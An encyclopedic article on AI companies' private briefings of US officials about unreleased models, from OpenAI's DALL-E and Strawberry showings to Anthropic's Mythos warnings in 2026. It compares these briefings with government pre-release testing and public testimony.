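# Private briefings of government officials on unreleased AI models

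## What a private briefing is, and how it differs from testing

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI showed American national security officials an unreleased AI model. Stephanie Palazzolo reported the meetings in The Information on 27 August, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of them. The technology was code-named Strawberry, and OpenAI released the first model built on it, o1-preview, on 12 September.

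A private briefing is a closed meeting in which an AI developer describes or shows an unreleased model to government officials, although no law requires it to. "Unreleased" means not yet generally available, so it includes models that only selected customers or partners can use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, was at that stage when the company briefed officials on it in April 2026. The public learns of these meetings mostly from journalists with anonymous sources, and occasionally from a company that confirms one.

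### Demonstration, notice, testing and testimony

In a private briefing, a company demonstrates a model to officials, while in testing it gives testers access to the model. News reports often treat the two as one. Two days after Palazzolo's story, the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements giving it access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. DailyAI's *OpenAI strikes security deal with US government, eyes $100 billion valuation* (2024) suggested that the Strawberry meetings "might have formed part of this new deal". McKay, in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, likewise connected them with OpenAI's promise of early access for safety testing. When OpenAI (2024) announced o1-preview, it described testing access rather than a briefing, saying it had begun to give the American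 and British institutes "early access to a research version of this model".

In a demonstration, the developer chooses the tasks and operates the model while officials watch. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defense employees in Washington on 21 April 2026, a week after opening the model to vetted users. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the audience that tiered access would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Agencies that wanted the model had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. That week OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, to get them vetted and signed up. The officials in Washington were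 responsible for public security but were also prospective users, which makes it hard to separate the demonstration from a sales presentation.

In a notice, the developer tells officials, aloud or in writing, that a model exists or is coming, and perhaps what it can do, without running it in front of them. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) cites an Anthropic official who said the company had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on Mythos. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed the company had briefed the Trump administration. But "brief" can describe a short phone call or a live demonstration, so these confirmations establish that officials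 had heard about Mythos, not whether they watched it work.

In pre-release testing, the government's own staff choose the tasks and run the model. The American and British institutes tested the full version of o1 this way before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the method. The testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it multi-step jobs to carry out with software tools in a virtual environment, and had scientists probe it by hand. Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) helped the American team with the hacking tests. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published a summary on 18 December.

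The hacking results illustrate why it matters who picks the tasks. The American team used 40 publicly available challenges, of which o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model 35 percent. The British team used a different set of 47, most of them unpublished. On the tasks it classed as "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 percent and the best comparison model 46 percent. NIST warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error and calls all the findings preliminary. Even so, whether an official ranked o1 first would have depended on which of these two results they saw.

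The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow work in classified settings, so testing can be as secret as any briefing.

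It is also voluntary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with CAISI rest on memoranda of understanding, which the companies and the government had recently updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. A voluntary review may still not be optional in practice. "But we of course did it," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the government's review of the company's Astra model in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

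Public testimony has the least in common with a private briefing. Witnesses answer questions from members of Congress in an open hearing. They usually appear by invitation, but the committee can subpoena those who decline. Altman first testified in 2023. He told Axios he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI afterwards, but it has not done so. A company has little reason to reveal an unreleased model at a hearing because its competitors can watch.

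| Kind of contact | Who chooses the tasks | Who operates the model | What record remains | What obliges the developer to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The developer | The developer | Usually nothing public; perhaps participants' notes | Nothing |
| Notice | No tasks | Nobody | At most a letter, email or meeting note, usually unpublished | Nothing, though some laws require separate written reports |
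| Pre-release testing | Government staff | Government staff | A written agreement and test results; sometimes a published summary | Only an agreement that the developer entered voluntarily |
| Public testimony | No tasks; members of Congress choose the questions | Usually nobody | A transcript and usually video | Usually only an invitation, with a subpoena in reserve |

One model can go through several of these. Strawberry had both a demonstration and government testing within a few months, which is probably one reason reporters confused the two.

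### The officials on the receiving end

No single office receives briefings for the whole US government. The recipients can also act on them in different ways. CAISI can test a model, the White House can press a company to change its release plans, and Congress can legislate.

- White House offices advise the president and coordinate the agencies. Two of them, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, talked to OpenAI about the release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, according to Juby Babu of Reuters, who was relaying another outlet's account of a company memo. The National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy, has also had a part in planning AI oversight.
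- The Commerce Department contains NIST, which contains CAISI. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing.
- The Treasury watches over the financial system, which AI-assisted hacking could damage. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, convened an urgent meeting after Anthropic had informed the government about Mythos, RTÉ reported.
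- The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive systems. Under the June 2026 executive order its director decides which models are capable enough for the voluntary review to cover.
- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of banks, power plants and other infrastructure. A briefing did not bring it access to the model: two unnamed sources told the reporters of Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that it could not use Mythos while some other agencies could.
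- In Congress, party leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote, committees draft bills and question agencies, and their staff do much of the detailed work. Anthropic executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on Mythos in mid-May 2026, as Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) records.

Outside the United States, the most important recipient is the UK AI Security Institute. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the name it used when it helped test o1. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, but its access now depends partly on the US government. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government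 has tested them. A British official confirmed the request.

### The gap between a finished model and its release

Developers can brief officials on unreleased models because they have working versions well before the public does. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and the company reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, six weeks later, and even then only selected partners got access.

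Outside testing takes up some of this time. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. That was apparently the longest documented access period among the recent models compared in miclchen's post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Four weeks is about the minimum that the testing guidelines quoted in that post recommend for a substantially new system.

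Some AI models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. There is also evidence of the capability gap beyond these anonymous accounts, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

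Companies can have competitive reasons to hold a model back, as well as safety reasons. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to speed up its own research, and rivals cannot train cheaper copies on its output. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

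An official can see none of this unless the developer allows it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns what a model can do around when it is released, and that it is unclear whether companies assess internal models in the same way as released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies use their strongest systems to build the next ones, so a decision about internal use today shapes which products exist later, and by then it is too late for an outsider to examine that decision.

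Proposals to narrow the gap take different approaches. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to report in writing on the models they use internally. The reports would cover scores on a few relevant tests, the kinds of work the models do, how long they run without human steering, and roughly how many employees have access. The public would get summaries, and regulators would get the sensitive details. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) instead proposes barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Officials would depend less on briefings under either plan, because they could check later claims against earlier written reports or try the released model themselves.

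Neither plan is in force across the industry, so developers still mostly decide what officials hear about an unreleased model, and when. Clark's stated reason for the Mythos briefing was that "the government has to know about this stuff". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports a less public-spirited motive from sources at leading AI companies, who said they were cooperating with the White House to avoid more drastic measures. Both motives can lie behind the same meeting, and an outsider can't tell them apart just from knowing that it took place. They would also need to know who gets the briefing, on what terms, and whether the developer is giving access selectively or using it to lobby.

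## OpenAI's demonstrations to officials, 2021 to 2025

Since at least 2021, OpenAI has been showing American officials models that the public could not use. Four cases up to early 2025 are publicly known, and the evidence for them is uneven. A single newspaper article is the source for the showings of DALL-E and GPT-4, and one anonymous person is the source for the Strawberry demonstrations. Attendees have given accounts only of the Washington event on 30 January 2025.

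### DALL-E and GPT-4

In 2021 OpenAI sent Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, to show lawmakers DALL-E, a model that creates images from written descriptions. The evidence is one sentence in *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (The New York Times, 7 June 2023). The sentence doesn't include the month, the lawmakers' names or a source. The source may well be Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's head of public policy, because the preceding lines relay her remarks that Altman had long preferred to engage with regulators early, and the DALL-E trip fits that argument.

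The newspaper dated the trip to when OpenAI "released" DALL-E, which is a little misleading because the company never opened the original model to the public. On 5 January 2021 it announced DALL-E on a web page of sample images, where visitors could swap words in ready-made captions but could not write their own. For each caption, the page showed the best 32 of 512 images, as ranked by a second model. In September 2022, OpenAI let anyone sign up to use the successor, DALL-E 2. So whichever month Sutskever went, he was showing lawmakers an unreleased model, though probably not a secret one. If he let them write their own captions, they would have learned more than visitors to the web page, but there is no account of what he did.

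The GPT-4 preview took place in January 2023, at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress organized by the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that hosts policy discussions. The New York Times reported that Altman answered questions and "previewed" the model. The breakfast was probably in the week of 26 January, when Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) places him in the city. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, about seven weeks later. Some members of the public used it sooner without knowing, because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which opened to people on a waiting list on 7 February, ran on an early version. Microsoft confirmed this only after OpenAI's launch.

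"Previewed" could mean that Altman ran GPT-4 in front of the lawmakers or that he only talked about it. The one detail in the newspaper's account is his claim that the new model had better security features, which he could have made without running it and which nobody at the breakfast could check in January. If he meant that the model was better at refusing harmful requests, OpenAI quantified the improvement in March, when it reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

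People familiar with Altman's other meetings told Semafor that he explained what ChatGPT could and could not do, and said to policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and understand at a human level. Their account does not mention GPT-4, but this doesn't contradict the later report. Altman had several meetings that week, and people who attend an off-the-record breakfast agree not to have its contents published. By the time the press reported the GPT-4 preview in June, there was little left to keep secret because the model had been public for almost three months.

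Most of what Altman showed Congress in 2023 was already public. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Altman demonstrated it at a breakfast in the Capitol with more than 20 lawmakers. In mid-May he showed it to 60 House members at a two-and-a-half-hour buffet dinner hosted by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican. He asked ChatGPT for a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then for a speech in which Johnson would introduce it. Lieu found the answers convincing. Guests could try the same requests themselves afterward, which officials can't do after a preview of an unreleased model.

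The two kinds of meeting are easy to confuse, partly because The New York Times did not make clear whether the Capitol breakfast was also the Aspen Institute's. If it was, the lawmakers saw a demonstration of ChatGPT and heard about its unreleased successor at the same breakfast.

### Strawberry

The direct evidence for the Strawberry demonstrations is one sentence in The Information. Palazzolo wrote that Altman's "team demonstrated the technology to American national security officials" in the summer of 2024, citing a person with direct knowledge of "those meetings". The plural implies at least two meetings, and "demonstrated" suggests that the officials saw the technology work. It is unclear whether Altman attended. The meetings took place before the story appeared on 27 August, so at least 16 days before OpenAI released o1-preview. If "summer" means June onwards, they took place at most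 about fifteen weeks before the release.

The sentence does not name an agency. "National security officials" could mean staff of the National Security Council, the Pentagon, an intelligence agency or the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Some later retellings name the National Security Agency (NSA) as the audience, but this goes beyond the original text and no second source confirms it. The mistake is easy to make because the phrase resembles the agency's name, and because Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, had joined OpenAI's board that June. McKay mentions his appointment in the same article as the demonstrations but does not claim that the agency attended them.

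There is no report of which tasks OpenAI ran at the summer meetings. Strawberry, which the company had earlier called Q*, was a way of training a model to work through a problem in steps before answering, and to spend longer on harder problems. The Information wrote that it might help with complex tasks, such as the math problems that chatbots struggled with, so math would have been an obvious choice. Security officials might have cared more about weapons. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it rated the model a "medium" risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on a scale from low to critical. It is not known whether anyone raised that subject at the meetings.

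It is not certain which model the officials saw. By August, as McKay relays, OpenAI was using Strawberry to generate training data for a later model, code-named Orion. It was also exploring a smaller "distilled" version, trained to imitate a larger model at lower cost, that could go into ChatGPT. "Strawberry" therefore referred to a technique that existed in more than one form. The officials may have seen a stronger model than the one the public got in September, or an earlier, rougher version of it.

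The terms of the meetings are also unknown, including whether they took place in a secure government facility, whether a confidentiality agreement applied, and which side requested them. The most important unknown is whether the officials could enter their own problems. If they could, the meetings were closer to informal tests than to demonstrations, and the officials could have learned much more.

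### How far to trust a single source

Journalists use "direct knowledge" for a source who did not get the information second-hand. The phrase is stronger than "familiar with the matter", but it doesn't necessarily mean the source attended the meetings. Someone who arranged them might also qualify, but would know less about what happened.

The person may also have had a motive. OpenAI was reportedly in talks that week to raise money at a valuation of $100 billion, as DailyAI noted, and a story that security officials wanted to see its next model could have helped the company. A government source could have had other reasons to talk. A motive matters less here because the story claimed only that the meetings took place, not that the officials were amazed or alarmed. An interested source can easily exaggerate a reaction, but inventing the meetings would have been riskier, since both OpenAI and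 the agencies would have known that the story was false. The lack of a public denial is only weak evidence that the meetings took place, because security agencies often don't comment on such things.

Other parts of the August reporting proved accurate. Strawberry was real, and OpenAI put a model based on it into ChatGPT within weeks. This suggests that Palazzolo had good sources on the company, but it doesn't confirm the meetings, because the person who described them may not have been the one who knew about the product.

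The number of articles repeating the story doesn't make it more credible. McKay and other retellings cite The Information, so they all rely on the same unnamed person. They can also mislead readers if someone added details in the retelling. An account from one independent witness would be far more informative than another retelling.

OpenAI had previewed GPT-4 for lawmakers the year before, and it would hold a larger preview in Washington five months later, which makes the story more credible. Overall, OpenAI probably showed some form of Strawberry to some national security officials that summer. No evidence supports claims about who they were, what they saw or what they thought of it.

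### The testing agreements of August 2024

While these meetings were going on, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman on 22 July, after press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They asked, among other things, whether the company would commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model) before deployment.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
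|---|---|
| Mid-July | Reuters reports that Strawberry exists |
| 22 July | Five senators ask Altman about government testing of OpenAI's next model |
| 1 August | Altman writes on X that OpenAI is working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to that model |
| 7 August | Altman posts a picture of strawberries |
| 27 August | The Information reports the demonstrations |
| 29 August | The institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
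| 12 September | OpenAI releases o1-preview |

This table omits the demonstrations because their only known date is "this summer." If they took place in June, they came before the senators' letter and before the press reported the name Strawberry. If they took place in mid-August, OpenAI had already promised early access, and the officials could have read about the technology in the news. So there's no way to tell whether the senators' questions had anything to do with the demonstrations. The letter is more likely to have influenced Altman's promise, which came ten days later and dealt with what the senators had asked about. But he wrote that his team had already been working on the agreement, so the letter may have affected only when he announced it.

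The agreements of 29 August were memoranda of understanding, one with each company, that set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would do research together on measuring what models can do and on assessing and reducing the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working with its British counterpart. NIST announced the agreements in a press release but did not publish the memoranda, so outsiders could not see, for instance, how long before a release the testers would get a model.

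The first public result was the American and British institutes' joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The institutes published it that November, a month before their summary of the o1 tests.

The dates and audience suggest that the Strawberry demonstrations were not part of this arrangement. They took place before the agreement existed, and OpenAI gave them to national security officials, whereas the institute belonged to the Commerce Department. McKay's retelling linked the two, but Palazzolo's sentence does not. OpenAI may have shown the model to security officials while it was negotiating with the institute, and each conversation may have helped the other. Different people at OpenAI may instead have handled them for different reasons.

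### The Washington event of January 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced its next preview publicly in its Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals published on 13 January 2025. It wrote that Altman would hold a gathering in Washington on 30 January to "preview the state of AI advancement" and how it could drive economic growth.

Six days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported the same event as a scoop, describing it as a "closed-door briefing" for government officials on that date. The column was mainly about a breakthrough that a leading company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce within weeks, "Ph.D.-level super-agents" able to do complex human tasks. It said several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. The column mentioned the briefing directly after the super-agents but did not claim that Altman would show them there.

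Other outlets made the connection, adding a detail that was not in the original report, as had happened with the NSA and Strawberry. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents"* said the presentation would reportedly feature the super-agents. Tech.co's *US Officials Get Closed Door Unveiling of OpenAI Super Agents* said a select group of officials would "meet" them.

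The Axios column cautioned that the AI world is full of hype and quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had complained about it. On 20 January Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

#### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI demonstrated Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report with citations. *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*, a New York Times story syndicated in Deccan Herald, describes the demonstration. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, asked the tool to imagine that Albert Einstein was a nominee for secretary of energy and to prepare a Senate staff member for Einstein's hearing. It wrote a report on Einstein's background and personality, with five questions that a senator could ask him.

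*The AI Deep State?*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American that drew on Axios' coverage, instead gives the product's name as Operator. That is almost certainly wrong, because the article describes the demonstrated technology as not yet released, and Operator, which uses a web browser to do things like order groceries, had been on sale since 23 January. Altman's words also point to Deep Research. The article quotes him telling the audience that "these things" might account for a single-digit percentage of economic value, and a few days later he wrote on X that Deep Research could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks.

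The super-agents may have been Deep Research. An unnamed "AI insider" in the Axios column spoke of "the ability to do deep research" on a new scale, which sounds like a hint at the product's name. One of the column's examples, an agent that analyzes an investment by combing through thousands of sources, describes the tool fairly, if generously. Another, an agent that plans a company retreat and books the dinner, is closer to Operator. The most dramatic example, an agent that designs, tests and delivers new payment software by itself, matches nothing OpenAI released that winter. The outlets that said officials would see the agents may therefore have been partly right about the product, but they badly overstated what it could do.

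OpenAI launched Deep Research on Sunday 2 February, three days after the event. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan could use it, with up to 100 requests a month. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got it on 25 February. The officials saw the underlying model even further ahead of its release. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the tool ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model that the company did not release separately until 16 April.

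In Washington, Weil said the tool could do research that would take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days". On its launch page three days later, OpenAI claimed that the tool did in tens of minutes what would take a human "many hours". The company also acknowledged that the tool sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumors, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. These would be serious faults in a briefing for a Senate hearing. Weil may have mentioned them, but the press accounts quote him only on what the tool could do.

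OpenAI also added safety information the day after the launch, in a note that it had rated the early version of o3 a medium risk. It promised that when it opened the tool to Plus subscribers, it would publish more in a system card, a developer's description of a model's tests and dangers.

#### What people in the room thought

A Politico reporter attended the event and wrote about it in *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025), published in the outlet's technology newsletter, *Digital Future Daily*. It took place in a rented office space near Capitol Hill. The audience included Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota; Lynne Parker, the White House technology adviser; and Doug Burgum, whom the Senate confirmed as interior secretary that day. According to The New American, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan also attended, as did two men who had recently left office,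 former deputy treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo and former House committee chair Patrick McHenry. Policy thinkers from outside government came too, so the event was much more open than a meeting with national security officials.

Axios' *AI+* (2025) gives the product little space and mainly covers OpenAI's pitch to Washington, made the same week that DeepSeek, a Chinese startup with a cheap and capable model, caused American technology stocks to fall sharply. The audience asked whether OpenAI still needed so much expensive computing power, and Altman insisted that it did. "No one pushed back", the reporter wrote, "at least not on the spot." The newsletter also reported that OpenAI announced a deal at the event to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The company was there to win support and government business as well as to inform officials.

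Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, gave the harshest review. In a Substack passage quoted in the Politico newsletter, he described "two hours of dog-and-pony show" and a "wholly unimpressive preview" of something other labs seemed to have demonstrated already.

Cass's low opinion of the preview is unsurprising, given his skepticism about AI. In American Compass' *Is it interesting to say that AI isn't that interesting*, he calls himself "deeply underwhelmed" by it, although he also credits o3 with extraordinary mathematical reasoning. In American Compass' *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*, he argues that people who expect AI to replace human judgment have a poor grasp of what judgment is. His claim about other laboratories was correct, however. Google had released a research tool for its Gemini chatbot under the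 same name, Deep Research, seven weeks earlier, in December 2024.

That doesn't make OpenAI's version a copy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions across many subjects, OpenAI reported that the model behind Deep Research answered 26.6 percent correctly, against 9.1 percent for o1. Part of the gain came from letting the newer model browse the web and run code, which o1 did not do in that comparison. The gain was still large, but a two-hour presentation built around a report on Einstein would not have shown it, so Cass could be right that the demonstration was unimpressive even if the technology was impressive.

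#### Whether it was the first

Axios described the event as the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for US government officials before an official release. If that is literally true, the Strawberry report is false, and so is the account of the GPT-4 breakfast, unless members of Congress don't count as officials. More likely, the claim came from OpenAI and meant something narrower, such as the first preview it had announced in advance. A company promoting a public event has little reason to mention earlier, unannounced meetings with security officials. Axios named no source for the claim, while Palazzolo had a source with direct knowledge. The Axios claim therefore lowers confidence in the Strawberry demonstrations slightly, if at all.

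In July 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* reported that OpenAI would open a Washington office called "The Workshop", where policymakers, educators and nonprofits could learn to use its tools and in some cases see products early. Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, explained the plan by saying that "our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist."

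## Briefings as warnings: Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026

Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview in spring 2026 largely to warn them that it was dangerous, whereas OpenAI had used its Washington event in January 2025 to show officials how useful its next product would be. Anthropic had found that the model could, with little human help, write working attacks on the security flaws it discovered. Such a warning is hard for officials to judge because it comes from the model's developer, and saying that a model can break into almost anything also advertises how capable it is.

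Anthropic has confirmed that it gave these briefings, so they are better established than the Strawberry demonstrations. But no published account gives the date of the first one, and most of the officials who attended remain unnamed.

### From the leak to the White House meeting

By February, Anthropic's own staff were alarmed. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company who studies how hackers could misuse its models, tried Mythos when it had just become available for internal review. Its capabilities staggered him, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which summarizes a Bloomberg feature.

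The public found out about Mythos by accident on 26 March. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement of Mythos, in which Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that more such models would follow that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The company planned to give access first to organizations that could use Mythos to secure their own software. It told Fortune that a small group of customers was already testing the model.

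Three days later Axios reported, in its *Behind the Curtain* column, that Anthropic was "privately warning top government officials" that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The column drew on unnamed AI executives and government officials. It did not specify which sources had described the warnings, or whether Anthropic had given them in meetings, by phone or in writing.

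On 7 April Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined as launch partners, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions contact with the government in one sentence, which states that the company had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model and its "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". It does not specify when the discussions began, which agencies took part or whether any officials saw the model run.

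The stronger statements came from unnamed company officials. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reports one official as saying that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government, including at CISA and CAISI, and that bringing the government in early "was a priority from the start". *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this phrase to the Glasswing announcement, but the announcement does not contain it. The source matters a little because a company is more accountable for a statement it publishes under its own name.

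On 13 April an Anthropic official confirmed to The Hill that the company had briefed senior officials before the model's external release (*Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert*, 2026). The timing is still slightly ambiguous, because many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, and some companies may have had access to the model before officials had heard of it.

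Jack Clark was probably the first Anthropic executive to confirm the contacts publicly. He spoke at a conference in Washington on the same day, although some press reports appeared only on the 14th or later. His exact words are uncertain. Alper's Reuters story, *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model* (2026), quoted him as saying "we're talking to them about Mythos". The verb is "talk" in *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), from Semafor, which hosted the conference, and "talked" in Cyber Daily. Only "talked" describes a briefing that had already happened, so The Hill's report is better evidence that one had. In all three versions of the remark, Clark adds that Anthropic would talk to the government about its next models.

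Anthropic was suing the Defense Department when these talks took place. The department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge had blocked President Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products, but an appeals court had declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation for now.

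On 17 April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Anthropic called the meeting a productive discussion of shared priorities, such as cybersecurity. The White House called it "introductory" and said it would have similar conversations with other AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Trump said he had "no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting.

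It is debatable whether this was a briefing. A Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026), says Amodei went there to brief senior officials. Axios' sources describe something closer to a negotiation, in which both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from how other departments could use Mythos. There is no report that Amodei demonstrated the model.

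### How early officials knew

In an article of 10 April, Nolan dates Anthropic's warnings to officials to "at least a month ago", so no later than about 10 March, and credits Axios. But the Axios column on the warnings was published only twelve days before the article and did not say when they had started. The earlier date may be right, but the column doesn't support it.

The Hill's account suggests a later date, at least for the White House. It says the White House stepped up its response "within days of being informed" of the technology. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic told specialist agencies, such as CAISI, first and the White House some weeks later. The phrase might also refer to the public announcement of 7 April, in which case it would not help date the private briefings.

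Better evidence of what the White House knew before the release comes from a telephone call in which Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives, including Amodei and Altman, about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying CNBC, dates the call to a week before Anthropic released Mythos. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* gives the same timing and adds Elon Musk to the participants.

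In the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) describe what appears to be the same call. Vance was alarmed that AI-assisted attacks could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns, whose local governments weren't equipped to cope. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. A White House briefing before the call had contributed to his concern.

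The Journal's reporters do not identify who gave that briefing. It could have been Anthropic, or government staff passing on what the company had told them. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes it more specifically as a briefing on Mythos. TheWrap also places the call two weeks after the release, in the week when Bloomberg reported that outsiders had gained access to Mythos. If that date is right, the briefing might have been Amodei's own visit on 17 April. But TheWrap more likely got the date wrong, because the participants in the two accounts largely match and the Journal called it rare for top officials to speak to so many technology executives at once.

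The first briefing must have come after 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got an early version of the model, and by 29 March, when Axios reported the warnings. It probably also came before the leak, because Fortune published its story late on a Thursday and Axios followed on the Sunday, which left only one working day to start warning several top officials. So March is the best estimate, though late February is possible.

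Officials outside the White House are easier to identify by agency, mostly because company officials named the agencies. Axios lists NIST where Defense One lists CAISI, NIST's testing arm, so these are probably the same contacts. Anthropic kept briefing officials after the limited release, when Mythos was still unavailable to the public.

| Officials | Date | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| "Top government officials", unnamed | By 29 March | Axios, from unnamed sources |
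| Vance, and perhaps others at the White House | Probably by early April | Ramkumar and colleagues, from people familiar with the matter; the briefer is unknown |
| Senior officials, including some at CISA and CAISI | Before the release of 7 April | Unnamed Anthropic officials; Defense One has the agencies and The Hill the timing |
| Wiles and Bessent | 17 April | Statements from both sides; Axios for Bessent's presence |
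| Chief information officers of federal agencies | 7 and 8 May | Washington Technology, from several unnamed sources |
| Members of the House Homeland Security Committee | Mid-May | Washington Technology |

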